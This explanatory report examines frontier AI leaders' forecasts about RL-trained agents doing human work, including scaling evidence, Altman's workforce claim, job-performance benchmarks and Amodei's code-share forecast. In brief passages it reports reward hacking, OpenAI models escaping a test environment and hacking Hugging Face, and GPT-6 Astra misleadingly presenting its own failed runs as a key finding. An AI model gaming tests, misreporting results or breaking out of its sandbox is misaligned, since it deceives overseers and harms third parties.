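# What frontier lab leaders have claimed about reinforcement-learning-trained agents automating work

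## How reinforcement learning trains agents, and what OpenAI and xAI said about scaling it

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. In 2024 and 2025 the heads of several of them made public forecasts about AI doing human work. Together, the forecasts describe a sequence in which more training by trial and error makes models more capable, capable models can serve as agents, firms put the agents to work, and people lose jobs. Agents pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. OpenAI and xAI made the claim that more of this training makes models more capable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, forecast that agents might join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would soon write most code and could remove half of entry-level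 white-collar jobs.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. Many of the job forecasts don't mention it, so readers often have to infer their connection to RL from how the same companies trained their agents.

### One training step

A language model gets its general knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large dataset. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

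For example, a model might be asked to fix a bug in a function so that the function passes a set of tests. The model writes several repairs, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A program runs the tests on each repair and scores it 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Engineers call this a verifiable reward, meaning a score that a machine can check without a human judge.

The software then compares the attempts with one another. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had their models make 16 attempts at each problem and subtracted the group's average score from each attempt's score. If 4 of the 16 pass, the average is 0.25, so every passing attempt gets +0.75 and every failing one gets −0.25. The software slightly changes the model's internal numbers to make the text of the passing attempts more probable and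 the text of the failing ones less probable. It repeats this process with other problems for thousands of rounds.

If all 16 attempts pass, or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Khatri and colleagues therefore permanently dropped any problem their model solved at least 90% of the time. A lab that wants to keep training needs a steady supply of tasks its model solves only some of the time. It also has to check the scoring rule, because the software rewards whatever passes the tests, including a trick that leaves the bug in place. Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI reported instances of it in its first reasoning model.

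Labs train agents with the same loop, but each attempt is longer. The lab builds an RL environment, which gives the model a task setting (such as a copy of a code repository or a mock web shop), tools and a scoring rule. The model opens files, runs commands, reads the error messages and tries again, often receiving a score only at the end. The method that Khatri and colleagues describe applies that one score equally to every piece of text in the attempt, whether or not it helped. Long tasks therefore yield little information for the computation they use. They also need an outcome that a program can check, which is easy for code but hard for a business plan.

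### What OpenAI and xAI reported

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Reasoning models are trained by RL to work through a problem at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1's performance "consistently improves with more reinforcement learning" and with more time spent thinking. The extra training uses compute once, while the extra thinking uses it every time somebody runs the model.

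The main evidence came from the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad. GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training, solved 12% of the 2024 problems, and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. On open-ended prompts, human graders strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for coding, mathematics and data analysis, where answers are easier to check, but did not prefer it for some language tasks.

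OpenAI released o3 seven months later, on 16 April 2025. In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025), it reported that after another tenfold increase in training compute, RL showed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining. OpenAI also used RL to train o3 to use tools and to decide when to use them, which connects the scaling claim directly to agents. Outside experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks.

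xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the largest claim. In xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), dated 9 July, the company said it had run RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. New infrastructure and algorithms had made the training six times as compute-efficient, and xAI had extended its verifiable training data from mainly mathematics and code to "many more domains". It reported smooth gains over more than ten times the compute used before. Next, it planned to move from verifiable rewards in controlled settings to complex real-world problems.

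That plan implies that the results so far came from other kinds of tasks. xAI's evidence was mostly exam questions. A version of Grok 4 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel scored 50.7% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic problems. The test closest to a job was Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, in which Grok 4 finished with an average net worth of $4,694, against $844 for human players. The numbers in these three announcements don't show whether the models could do a week of somebody's job.

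### What a tenfold increase buys, and what it costs

OpenAI's o1 charts plot exam accuracy against compute on a logarithmic axis. The points fall roughly on a straight line, which means that each tenfold increase in compute adds a roughly constant gain in accuracy. This pattern is called log-linear scaling. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) read off the chart that a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised o1's score on the AIME from about 33% to about 66%, or about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

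A constant gain per tenfold sounds generous until one prices it. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units of compute and RL starts at 1.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Total compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |

Each row brings about the same improvement, but the first tenfold increase in RL takes 9 extra units of compute and the third takes 900. When RL was a small share of training compute, a lab could multiply it by ten and barely change the total. Once RL matches pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total more than fivefold. Ord puts the step from o1 to o3 near the top of such a table. xAI described Grok 4 as having reached the row where RL and pretraining are equal.

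Ord also compared RL training with longer thinking time. On the same exam, a hundredfold increase in thinking time raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy only half as much, so the same gain would take 10,000 times the RL compute. He estimated that a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need about a million times more RL compute, which no one can build. He thought labs could perhaps make one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5, and that later progress would rely on longer thinking, which raises the cost of every use.

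The cost arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the figure of a million is much less certain. Ord calls it an educated guess. He combined a slope from a few charts of results on one exam, which OpenAI had published without numbers on the compute axis, with other people's estimates of how much pretraining can be replaced by thinking time. His figure also assumes that the training method stays the same. A sixfold efficiency gain, like the one xAI reported, gives most of the benefit of a tenfold increase in compute without any extra chips.

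Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, tested the scaling claim more directly. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL runs, mainly on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and found that the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

Here *C* is the RL compute, *R*₀ is the starting pass rate and *A* is the ceiling. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs. If *B* is 1, increasing compute from a tenth of *C*mid to *C*mid raises the share of the possible gain from 9% to 50%. The next tenfold increase brings it to 91%, and the one after that adds only 8 points. The middle of such a curve looks like the straight lines in the company charts.

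Their largest run supports the labs' claim that RL can scale smoothly and predictably. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training and used it to predict the next 50,000, and the results followed the prediction closely. But for a given model and set of problems, performance approaches a ceiling, which for their best recipe on a small model was a pass rate of 61%. Less careful recipes levelled off lower, and fixing the numerical precision of one layer raised an earlier recipe's ceiling from 52% to 61%.

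Longer reasoning, larger batches and a bigger pretrained model each raised the ceiling. The bigger model was the most useful change, because it overtook the small model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. So "more compute = better performance" is a fair description of successive products, in which everything improves at once, but a poor one of a single model trained for longer. Khatri and colleagues left RL for multi-step, tool-using agents to future work, so their curve provides little evidence about the kind of training that the job forecasts depend on.

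### Whether trained skills carry over

The jobs claim depends less on the shape of the curve than on generalization, which is whether a model does well on tasks outside its training set. An office worker deals with new software, odd requests and local habits every week, and no lab can build a training environment for each.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the labs' own behaviour shows whether human-level AI is close. They pay a supply chain of companies to build environments that teach models to navigate a browser or build a financial model in Excel, although people don't need to rehearse every program they might one day use. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, human-level AI is not close. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is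 a certain kind of immune cell. An AI lab could train a model for that task, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist makes a hundred such judgements in a working day.

Patel raised a version of this argument with Amodei in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In this version, a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and custom environments to learn PowerPoint. Patel attributed the argument to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, but warned that his paraphrase might not match Sutton's view.

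Amodei replied by comparing RL to the early GPT models. GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, learned from a narrow collection of literary text, and getting better at that text did not help much with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad scrape of the internet and began to generalize. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, performing a crude statistical regression that nobody had taught it. Amodei thinks RL is broadening in the same way, from math contests to code and now to many other tasks. On this account, the training environments give the model breadth, and no one expects them to cover every skill. He added that Anthropic sees log-linear gains on a wide variety of RL tasks.

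Amodei was very confident about tasks with a checkable result, such as programming. His one doubt was about tasks whose results a program can't check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. He was "almost certain" there was a path to these, but allowed that models might get only part of the way. Patel asked why it should matter which tasks a machine can check if the skills really carry over. Amodei answered that models already generalize substantially from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones.

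Patel's dilemma is too simple, because a lab might build an Excel environment just because customers want good spreadsheets this year, whatever it believes about how models will learn in five years. Training a common skill once is also more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools, but his argument is about skills specific to one firm or job. Amodei's analogy is also flawed, because the broad data that helped GPT-2 was already on the internet, whereas people have to build RL environments and write a scoring rule for each. He also gave no figures to support the comparison.

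The published evidence mildly supports Amodei when the tasks are similar. Khatri and colleagues trained models on one collection of mathematics problems, and the models also improved on the AIME. Their scores on familiar and unfamiliar tests generally rose together. Runs with small batches, however, kept improving on problems like those in training after they had stopped improving on outside benchmarks, which a lab would miss if it watched only its own training curve. The step from one set of mathematics problems to another is also much smaller than the step from mathematics to the biologist's slides.

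### The scaling claim in late 2026

The broadest public measure of whether models have kept improving is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before that. Extending the trend from scores through August gave a projection of about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. The best model scored about 150 in October 2025, when Ord wrote his essay, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 the following June, a faster rise than 14 points a year. The index had not shown by then the slowdown that a reader of the essay might have expected, whether or not RL still took little compute.

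It is unclear how much of the rise comes from RL, because the index scores finished models, and a new model usually differs from the last in its pretraining, data and thinking time as well as its RL. Epoch also counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so there is no later group without heavy RL to compare with. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* dates the speed-up to April 2024, five months before o1, and describes it as only roughly coinciding with the labs' turn to RL.

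*RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, gives better evidence for RL's share of the gains. It reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of OpenAI's gains therefore came from RL and other training after pretraining. If that is right, it is close to a natural experiment, because the pretrained model stayed the same. But Ord's analysis of the first reasoning models suggests that most of their improvement came from thinking for longer, which RL made useful. The two effects arrived together and are hard to separate.

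xAI, which staked the most on RL, has not pulled ahead. In Epoch's data Grok 4 scored 146.9 in July 2025, less than a point behind the best model of the day. Grok 4.6 scored 156.2 in August 2026, about six points behind the leader. That is a gain of some 8.5 points a year, well below the pace of the frontier, although xAI's rivals were scaling RL too and the scores cannot show where it lost ground.

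In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, after its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August.

It is still unclear whether these models can do a job, despite their high scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

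## Altman's claim that agents would join the workforce

At least part of Altman's best-known forecast about agents set a lower standard than Epoch's. In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, he wrote that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies".

No outcome could have proved Altman wrong, because he applied "may" to both parts of the sentence and gave no probability. A handful of useful agents would also be enough to count as the "first". He put "join the workforce" in quotation marks and did not define it. The phrase could mean that an agent has a role, remembers last week's work and answers for mistakes, as an employee does, or only that a firm gives it tasks it would otherwise have paid somebody to do, which is easy to achieve.

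Changing the output of companies is much harder. The change would have to show up in products shipped or customers served, and go beyond what the firms would have managed without agents. "Materially" suggests an effect that an owner would notice, but Altman named no measure for this either. A firm can use agents all day without getting more done if its staff spend the time they save checking the agents' work.

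Some coverage dropped the hedge. VentureBeat quoted the sentence correctly, but under a heading in which agents "will join the workforce this year".

A month later, in *Three Observations* (2025), Altman wrote that agents would "eventually feel like virtual co-workers". His example was a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision and would be "surprisingly bad" at some things. The economic effect would come from the number of such agents, which could be a thousand or a million. He gave no date, and he expected people to spend 2025 mostly as they had spent 2024, which fits awkwardly with the idea that agents would materially change what companies produce that year.

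In June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2025 had already "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". The same month, Fortune (2025) reported him as saying that agents could now do the work of entry-level employees. Both statements are about what agents can do. He also wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that recent AI systems could "significantly amplify the output of people using them", and that scientists reported being two or three times more productive than before AI. These remarks concern individual people and AI in general, and he gave no figures for any company's output.

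### The agents OpenAI released in 2025

OpenAI released four notable agents between January and July 2025, and it trained all of them with reinforcement learning.

Operator came out on 23 January. It did chores such as filling in forms and ordering groceries in a web browser, looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), Operator's model combined GPT-4o's ability to read images with reasoning learned through RL. Operator still had trouble making slideshows and managing calendars, and it handed control back to the user for logins and payments.

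Deep research followed ten days later. It reads web pages and files for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes training on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, with the same RL methods as o1. Some tasks had a known answer. For more open-ended ones, a reasoning model graded each attempt against a rubric, which is a list of what a good answer should contain. This allows training on tasks whose answers a simple program can't check, but it rewards whatever the grading model scores highly.

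OpenAI released Codex, a programming agent, on 16 May. It works on a copy of a company's code, writes a feature or fixes a bug in 1 to 30 minutes, and offers the change for review. OpenAI trained it with RL on real coding tasks to rerun tests until they passed and to write code in a style that human reviewers like. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) lists four outside firms that had tried it. At one, Superhuman, product managers could make small code changes themselves and needed an engineer only for review. OpenAI warned that people still had to check all of the agent's code before using it.

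ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July, combined Operator with deep research and added a command line, so that one agent could research a restaurant and then book the table. Edward Sun, who worked on it, explained the training in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. The team put all the tools on one virtual machine, gave the model hard tasks and rewarded it for finishing them correctly and efficiently, without telling it when to use each tool. Sun's colleague Casey Chu said that training needed perhaps thousands of these machines, and that real websites kept going down or hitting capacity limits. Altman's forecast therefore depended on RL working outside exams, although he did not mention RL in the post.

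### Whether the forecast came true in 2025

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, thought Altman's claim had failed. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, he compared the year with what OpenAI had led people to expect. He quoted Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, who had said that ChatGPT would start "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. That is a fair test of what Weil said, but Altman's claim would be true if agents had joined the workforce in just one trade.

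On the looser reading of Altman's claim, the first agents had joined the workforce in programming. Outside firms were giving Codex real work by May, and *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Altman told developers in January 2026 that engineers were moving from writing code by hand to directing models that write it.

There is much less evidence that agents had changed what companies produced, and some of the best comes from OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that at the start of 2026 the company's median researcher used coding agents "only in modest amounts". Until June, agents in its research organization ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. These researchers write code for a living at the company that makes the agents. If half of them made at most modest use of agents at the end of 2025, an ordinary insurer or retailer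 can hardly have materially changed its output by using them. A few heavy users might have got much more done, but Altman's claim was about the output of companies.

Codex passed 2 million weekly users in early 2026, soon after the deadline, and its usage had grown fivefold since the start of the year, according to a Reuters report cited in the encyclopedia article *OpenAI Codex (AI agent)*. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these tools, called 2026 the year that agentic engineering "really took off" at OpenAI, as it had for nearly everyone else. Altman was right that agents would start doing paid work in 2025, at least in programming, but his prediction about company output was too early.

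The office chores Weil had described also took longer. In September 2026, about twenty months after Operator had struggled with calendars, OpenAI listed online forms, customer records and calendars among the tasks its new model, GPT-6 Astra, could take on. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, so someone would still need to catch many errors.

### Tests on paid work

The number of users shows that people find agents worth trying. Several groups have tested whether the agents' work is good enough to pay for, and their results seem to contradict each other.

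The most favourable results come from OpenAI, which reported in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that experts had judged the agent's work at least as good as a person's in roughly half the cases on an internal benchmark. The tasks came from professionals in many occupations, and top performers had produced the human work used for comparison. The agent scored 45.5% on SpreadsheetBench, a test of editing realistic spreadsheets, on which people score 71.3%.

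GDPval, which OpenAI published two months later, works much like the internal benchmark. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experts compare two finished pieces of work without knowing which one a model produced, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. The best model in the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 48%. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored about 71%.

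Epoch's test suggests that AI could do less than 71% of professional work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They marked the results against the requirements that an employee's work has to meet, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. In October, the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. Hong tested newer models in November and reached the same conclusion.

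In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then misleadingly presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Epoch's results also understate how much of the job AI has taken over. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. If tasks are removed once AI can do them, AI will keep failing the ones that remain, even as more of the job is automated.

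The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, gave far lower scores. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. Human graders compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent in the first round succeeded on 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%, according to figures quoted in a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues. In 45.6% of the failures the work was below professional standard, and in 35.7% it was incomplete or malformed. These agents are more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

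Much of the disagreement between the tests comes from their different standards for accepting work. Suppose a job has ten requirements and an agent has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would meet all ten in about 1.3% of jobs. At 95% per requirement, it would get 60% of jobs fully right, and at 99%, 90%. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true figures will differ, but an agent can do most of a job and still disappoint nearly every client. It also follows that acceptance could rise fast once agents get close to meeting every requirement. GDPval is more lenient because a model wins if its work beats one person's, even when both pieces need correcting.

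Missing context also matters. A GDPval task comes with the instructions and files that the worker needs, but Epoch's models had to work out more for themselves. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's style to copy. Freelance projects are also longer, which gives an agent more chances to go wrong. The average project in the Remote Labor Index takes a professional several days, while a typical GDPval task takes about one. But length may not be the best predictor of success. When OpenAI tested deep research on expert tasks, success was more closely related to a task's estimated economic value than to the number of hours a person would need.

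Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of GDP. They argue that many ordinary tasks can't justify the price of the best models, so a test should focus on fields where those models matter most. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on it in November 2026, despite doing badly at software engineering. Choosing fields this way makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but Altman's forecast was about companies in general, so GDPval's spread of ordinary occupations is a better guide to it.

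### The automated research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI set more exact targets of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had built the intern, by which it meant a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that GPT-6 Astra was the intern he had wanted.

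This is a better forecast than the one in *Reflections* because it has a deadline and OpenAI published figures on the result. But OpenAI did all the measuring, and Fortune (2026) specified that the company had met the goal according to its own metrics.

The most widely quoted figure is that by mid-August the research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so the figure measures running time and isn't a count of researchers, though Jungco (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that it may sound like extra researchers. Someone who leaves four agents running for six hours each adds three agent-workdays, whether or not the agents solve the problem.

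A better agent can even lower the number of agent-workdays. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task, whereas OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 and scored lower. A thousand such tasks would take Sol 156 agent-workdays and Astra only 83, so by this measure the weaker model would seem to contribute almost twice as much labour.

Spending also measures use. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, as much as many professional salaries. A customer who paid that would need a lot of extra output to justify the expense.

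The figures on completed tasks are more informative. Success rates generally rose between January and July, including on harder tasks. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours, somebody had to intervene. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition, since an intern works under direction, but the definition also includes tasks of a few days, which are several times longer and would presumably need more help. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge success and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If those were mostly open-ended tasks, the success rates overstate the agents' performance.

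There are some signs that agents have replaced human help. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although OpenAI had also acquired much more computing power by then. The company does not expect research as a whole to speed up in proportion to these numbers, because the hardest tasks to automate become the bottleneck.

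Choosing what to work on is one of those tasks. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and very little of the text its agents produce is high-level planning. That is weak evidence by itself, because planning takes few words even when people do it. But Hong and colleagues, working outside OpenAI, found a similar weakness. The models they tested could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments, and the model that misread its own failed pilot was the one Pachocki had called the intern. An intern can leave decisions about what to pursue to a supervisor, but agents will have to make many more of them to meet OpenAI's March 2028 target. OpenAI reports strong progress towards that target.

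## Amodei's claim that AI would write most code

Amodei's best-known forecast about programming is easier to check than Altman's because it gave a number and a deadline. On 10 March 2025, Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, asked him on stage how AI would affect jobs. Amodei answered with the example of programming, where he thought AI was progressing fastest, and where a program can score a model's work automatically during training. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it.

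That puts the 90% between June and September 2025, and the rest in March 2026. Amodei expected AI to reach 90% but described the rest only as a possibility. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, choose its overall design, fit it to other people's code and judge whether it was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as they had to do those things. He said AI would eventually take over these "little islands" too, but gave no date.

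Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it, and the counting method can greatly change AI's share. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a 300-line script to plot the results of one experiment, runs it once and deletes it, then writes 100 lines of the company's product by hand. AI's share is 75% if every line counts, but zero if only the code the company keeps counts.

### Whether it came true on time

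In September 2025, as the six months ran out, Amodei said that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the 90% forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked if he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams", but several news articles reported the broader version.

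Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed the claim that autumn in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He judged that the forecast was wrong even if read charitably as applying only to Anthropic. He believed that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines, meaning those accepted into a shared codebase, on a minority of teams, but more like 50% across the company.

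Greenblatt counted the kinds of work that Anthropic's employees do or might otherwise have done. His count includes extras that AI makes easy to produce, such as a web page for viewing an experiment's results, even if nobody would have built them by hand. It excludes code that models write while practising during RL, training data they generate, and probably scripts that never get merged. He thought a count of every useful script would have come closer to 90% than to 50%. Amodei's statement was therefore roughly right on a very broad count, though Greenblatt doubted that most listeners understood it that way.

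The 50% figure came partly from private conversations with Anthropic employees, so readers couldn't check it either. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish an official number and explain what it included. He guessed the forecast would come true between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it.

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers, but that 90% of lines was "a very weak criterion". He said people had misunderstood him as predicting that companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers. Some critics may have made that mistake, but Greenblatt was disputing the 90% figure for code itself.

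### Anthropic's later figures

Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, wrote in January 2026 that AI produced all of his code and "pretty much 100%" of the company's. An Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70% to 90% (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*).

In June, Anthropic published something like the number Greenblatt had wanted. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that its leaders' higher estimates, of 90% or more, included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged into production. The 80% figure is also conservative, because Anthropic's software fails to trace some of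 Claude's lines, and the lines not credited to Claude include code that other programs generated automatically.

By September 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, according to the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. The prospectus became public in late October, and LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported a 90% figure from it on 27 October. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the September figure in an amended version on 2 November. Companies are liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, so the number deserves more trust than a remark on stage. But a contribution may not be the same unit as a merged line, and some of the apparent rise since May could come from the change of measure.

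Amodei gave his informal 90% figure almost a year before the official one, which came a full year after the last date in his forecast. Greenblatt's guess was closer but may also have been a little early, since "more than 80%" in May 2026 leaves open whether the share had reached 90% by then. It is harder to tell whether AI was writing essentially all of Anthropic's code by March 2026, because nobody has published how many of the untraced lines people wrote. Amodei had said only that this might happen.

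### Other companies

Most of the industry was much further behind. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI generated about 30% of the company's code, and Salesforce gave a similar figure. Nolan also cites a January 2026 study in *Science* that examined Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that AI had written about 29% of those from the United States, and a smaller share of those from elsewhere.

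One of the latest industry-wide estimates, from February 2026, is that AI wrote 26.9% of production code. The figure appears in a short blog post, *METR Redesigns Its AI Productivity Study* (2026), and is a rough guide at best. The share has probably grown since then. Anthropic reports that the proportion of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, although this counts projects with any agent activity and doesn't measure how much code the agents wrote. Amodei's forecast was badly wrong for the industry as a whole, since AI was writing less than a third of the code at about the time he thought it might be writing nearly all of it.

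### Why code share is not speed-up

Even a correct figure for code share, the percentage of code that AI writes, doesn't show how much faster the work gets done. Patel put this to Amodei with the example of compilers, the programs that turn what a programmer types into instructions for the machine. Compilers already write all the lines that a computer runs, and programmers still have jobs. Amodei agreed, and set out a ladder of increasingly strong claims:

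1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes all of the lines.
3. AI does 90% of software engineers' tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does all of the tasks that engineers do today.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

Amodei thinks the fifth will happen, but he expects engineers to find new work, such as managing AI, even after the fourth. In January 2026 he said the industry might be only six to twelve months away from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, so the forecast window ends in January 2027. Progress towards this at Anthropic has been rapid. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended programming problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude judged the results, and employees chose which problems to give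 Claude.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows why the first claim is so much weaker than the third. It gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of the job gets faster:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the affected part, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and 60% on design, testing, reviews and meetings. If AI cuts coding time by nine tenths, coding falls from 40% of the old week to 4%. The other 60% is unchanged, so the job takes 64% of the original time, a speed-up of 1.56.

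A tenfold improvement in coding is realistic for some tasks. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude took about two hours to find out why training jobs were crashing, which would normally take two or three days. But even if coding took no time at all, the engineer in the example would work only 1.67 times as fast. Dubach (2026), a technology blogger, says writing code makes up 25% to 35% of software development, in which case instant coding would make development only 1.33 to 1.54 times as fast.

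Amodei told Patel that there was "a big difference in productivity" between AI writing 90% of the lines and writing all of them. He could be right, because the last tenth of the lines can take much more than a tenth of the coding time. In the example above, removing the last tenth of the coding time hardly helps. But if the lines that AI can't write are the hardest and take up half of all coding time, an engineer whose AI writes the other 90% saves only a fifth of the week, a speed-up of 1.25. Having AI write the remaining lines too would raise the speed-up to 1.67.

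The formula also holds only if the rest of the job stays the same. Agents that can test and debug increase *p*, but somebody still has to read what they write, and Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck. Engineers also take on work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of error. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years, because nobody there would have spent that long on them.

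### Measurements of speed-up

The best-known experiment found that AI slowed programmers down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large projects into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. This kept them from saving the easiest work for AI and let METR compare the same people with and without it.

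Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Dubach notes that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. This is a strong reason to distrust programmers' estimates of their own speed-up, but the slowdown itself is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers' speed now. METR collected its data between February and June 2025, before most of the progress in coding agents, and the participants knew their projects so well that they probably had less to gain from help than most programmers.

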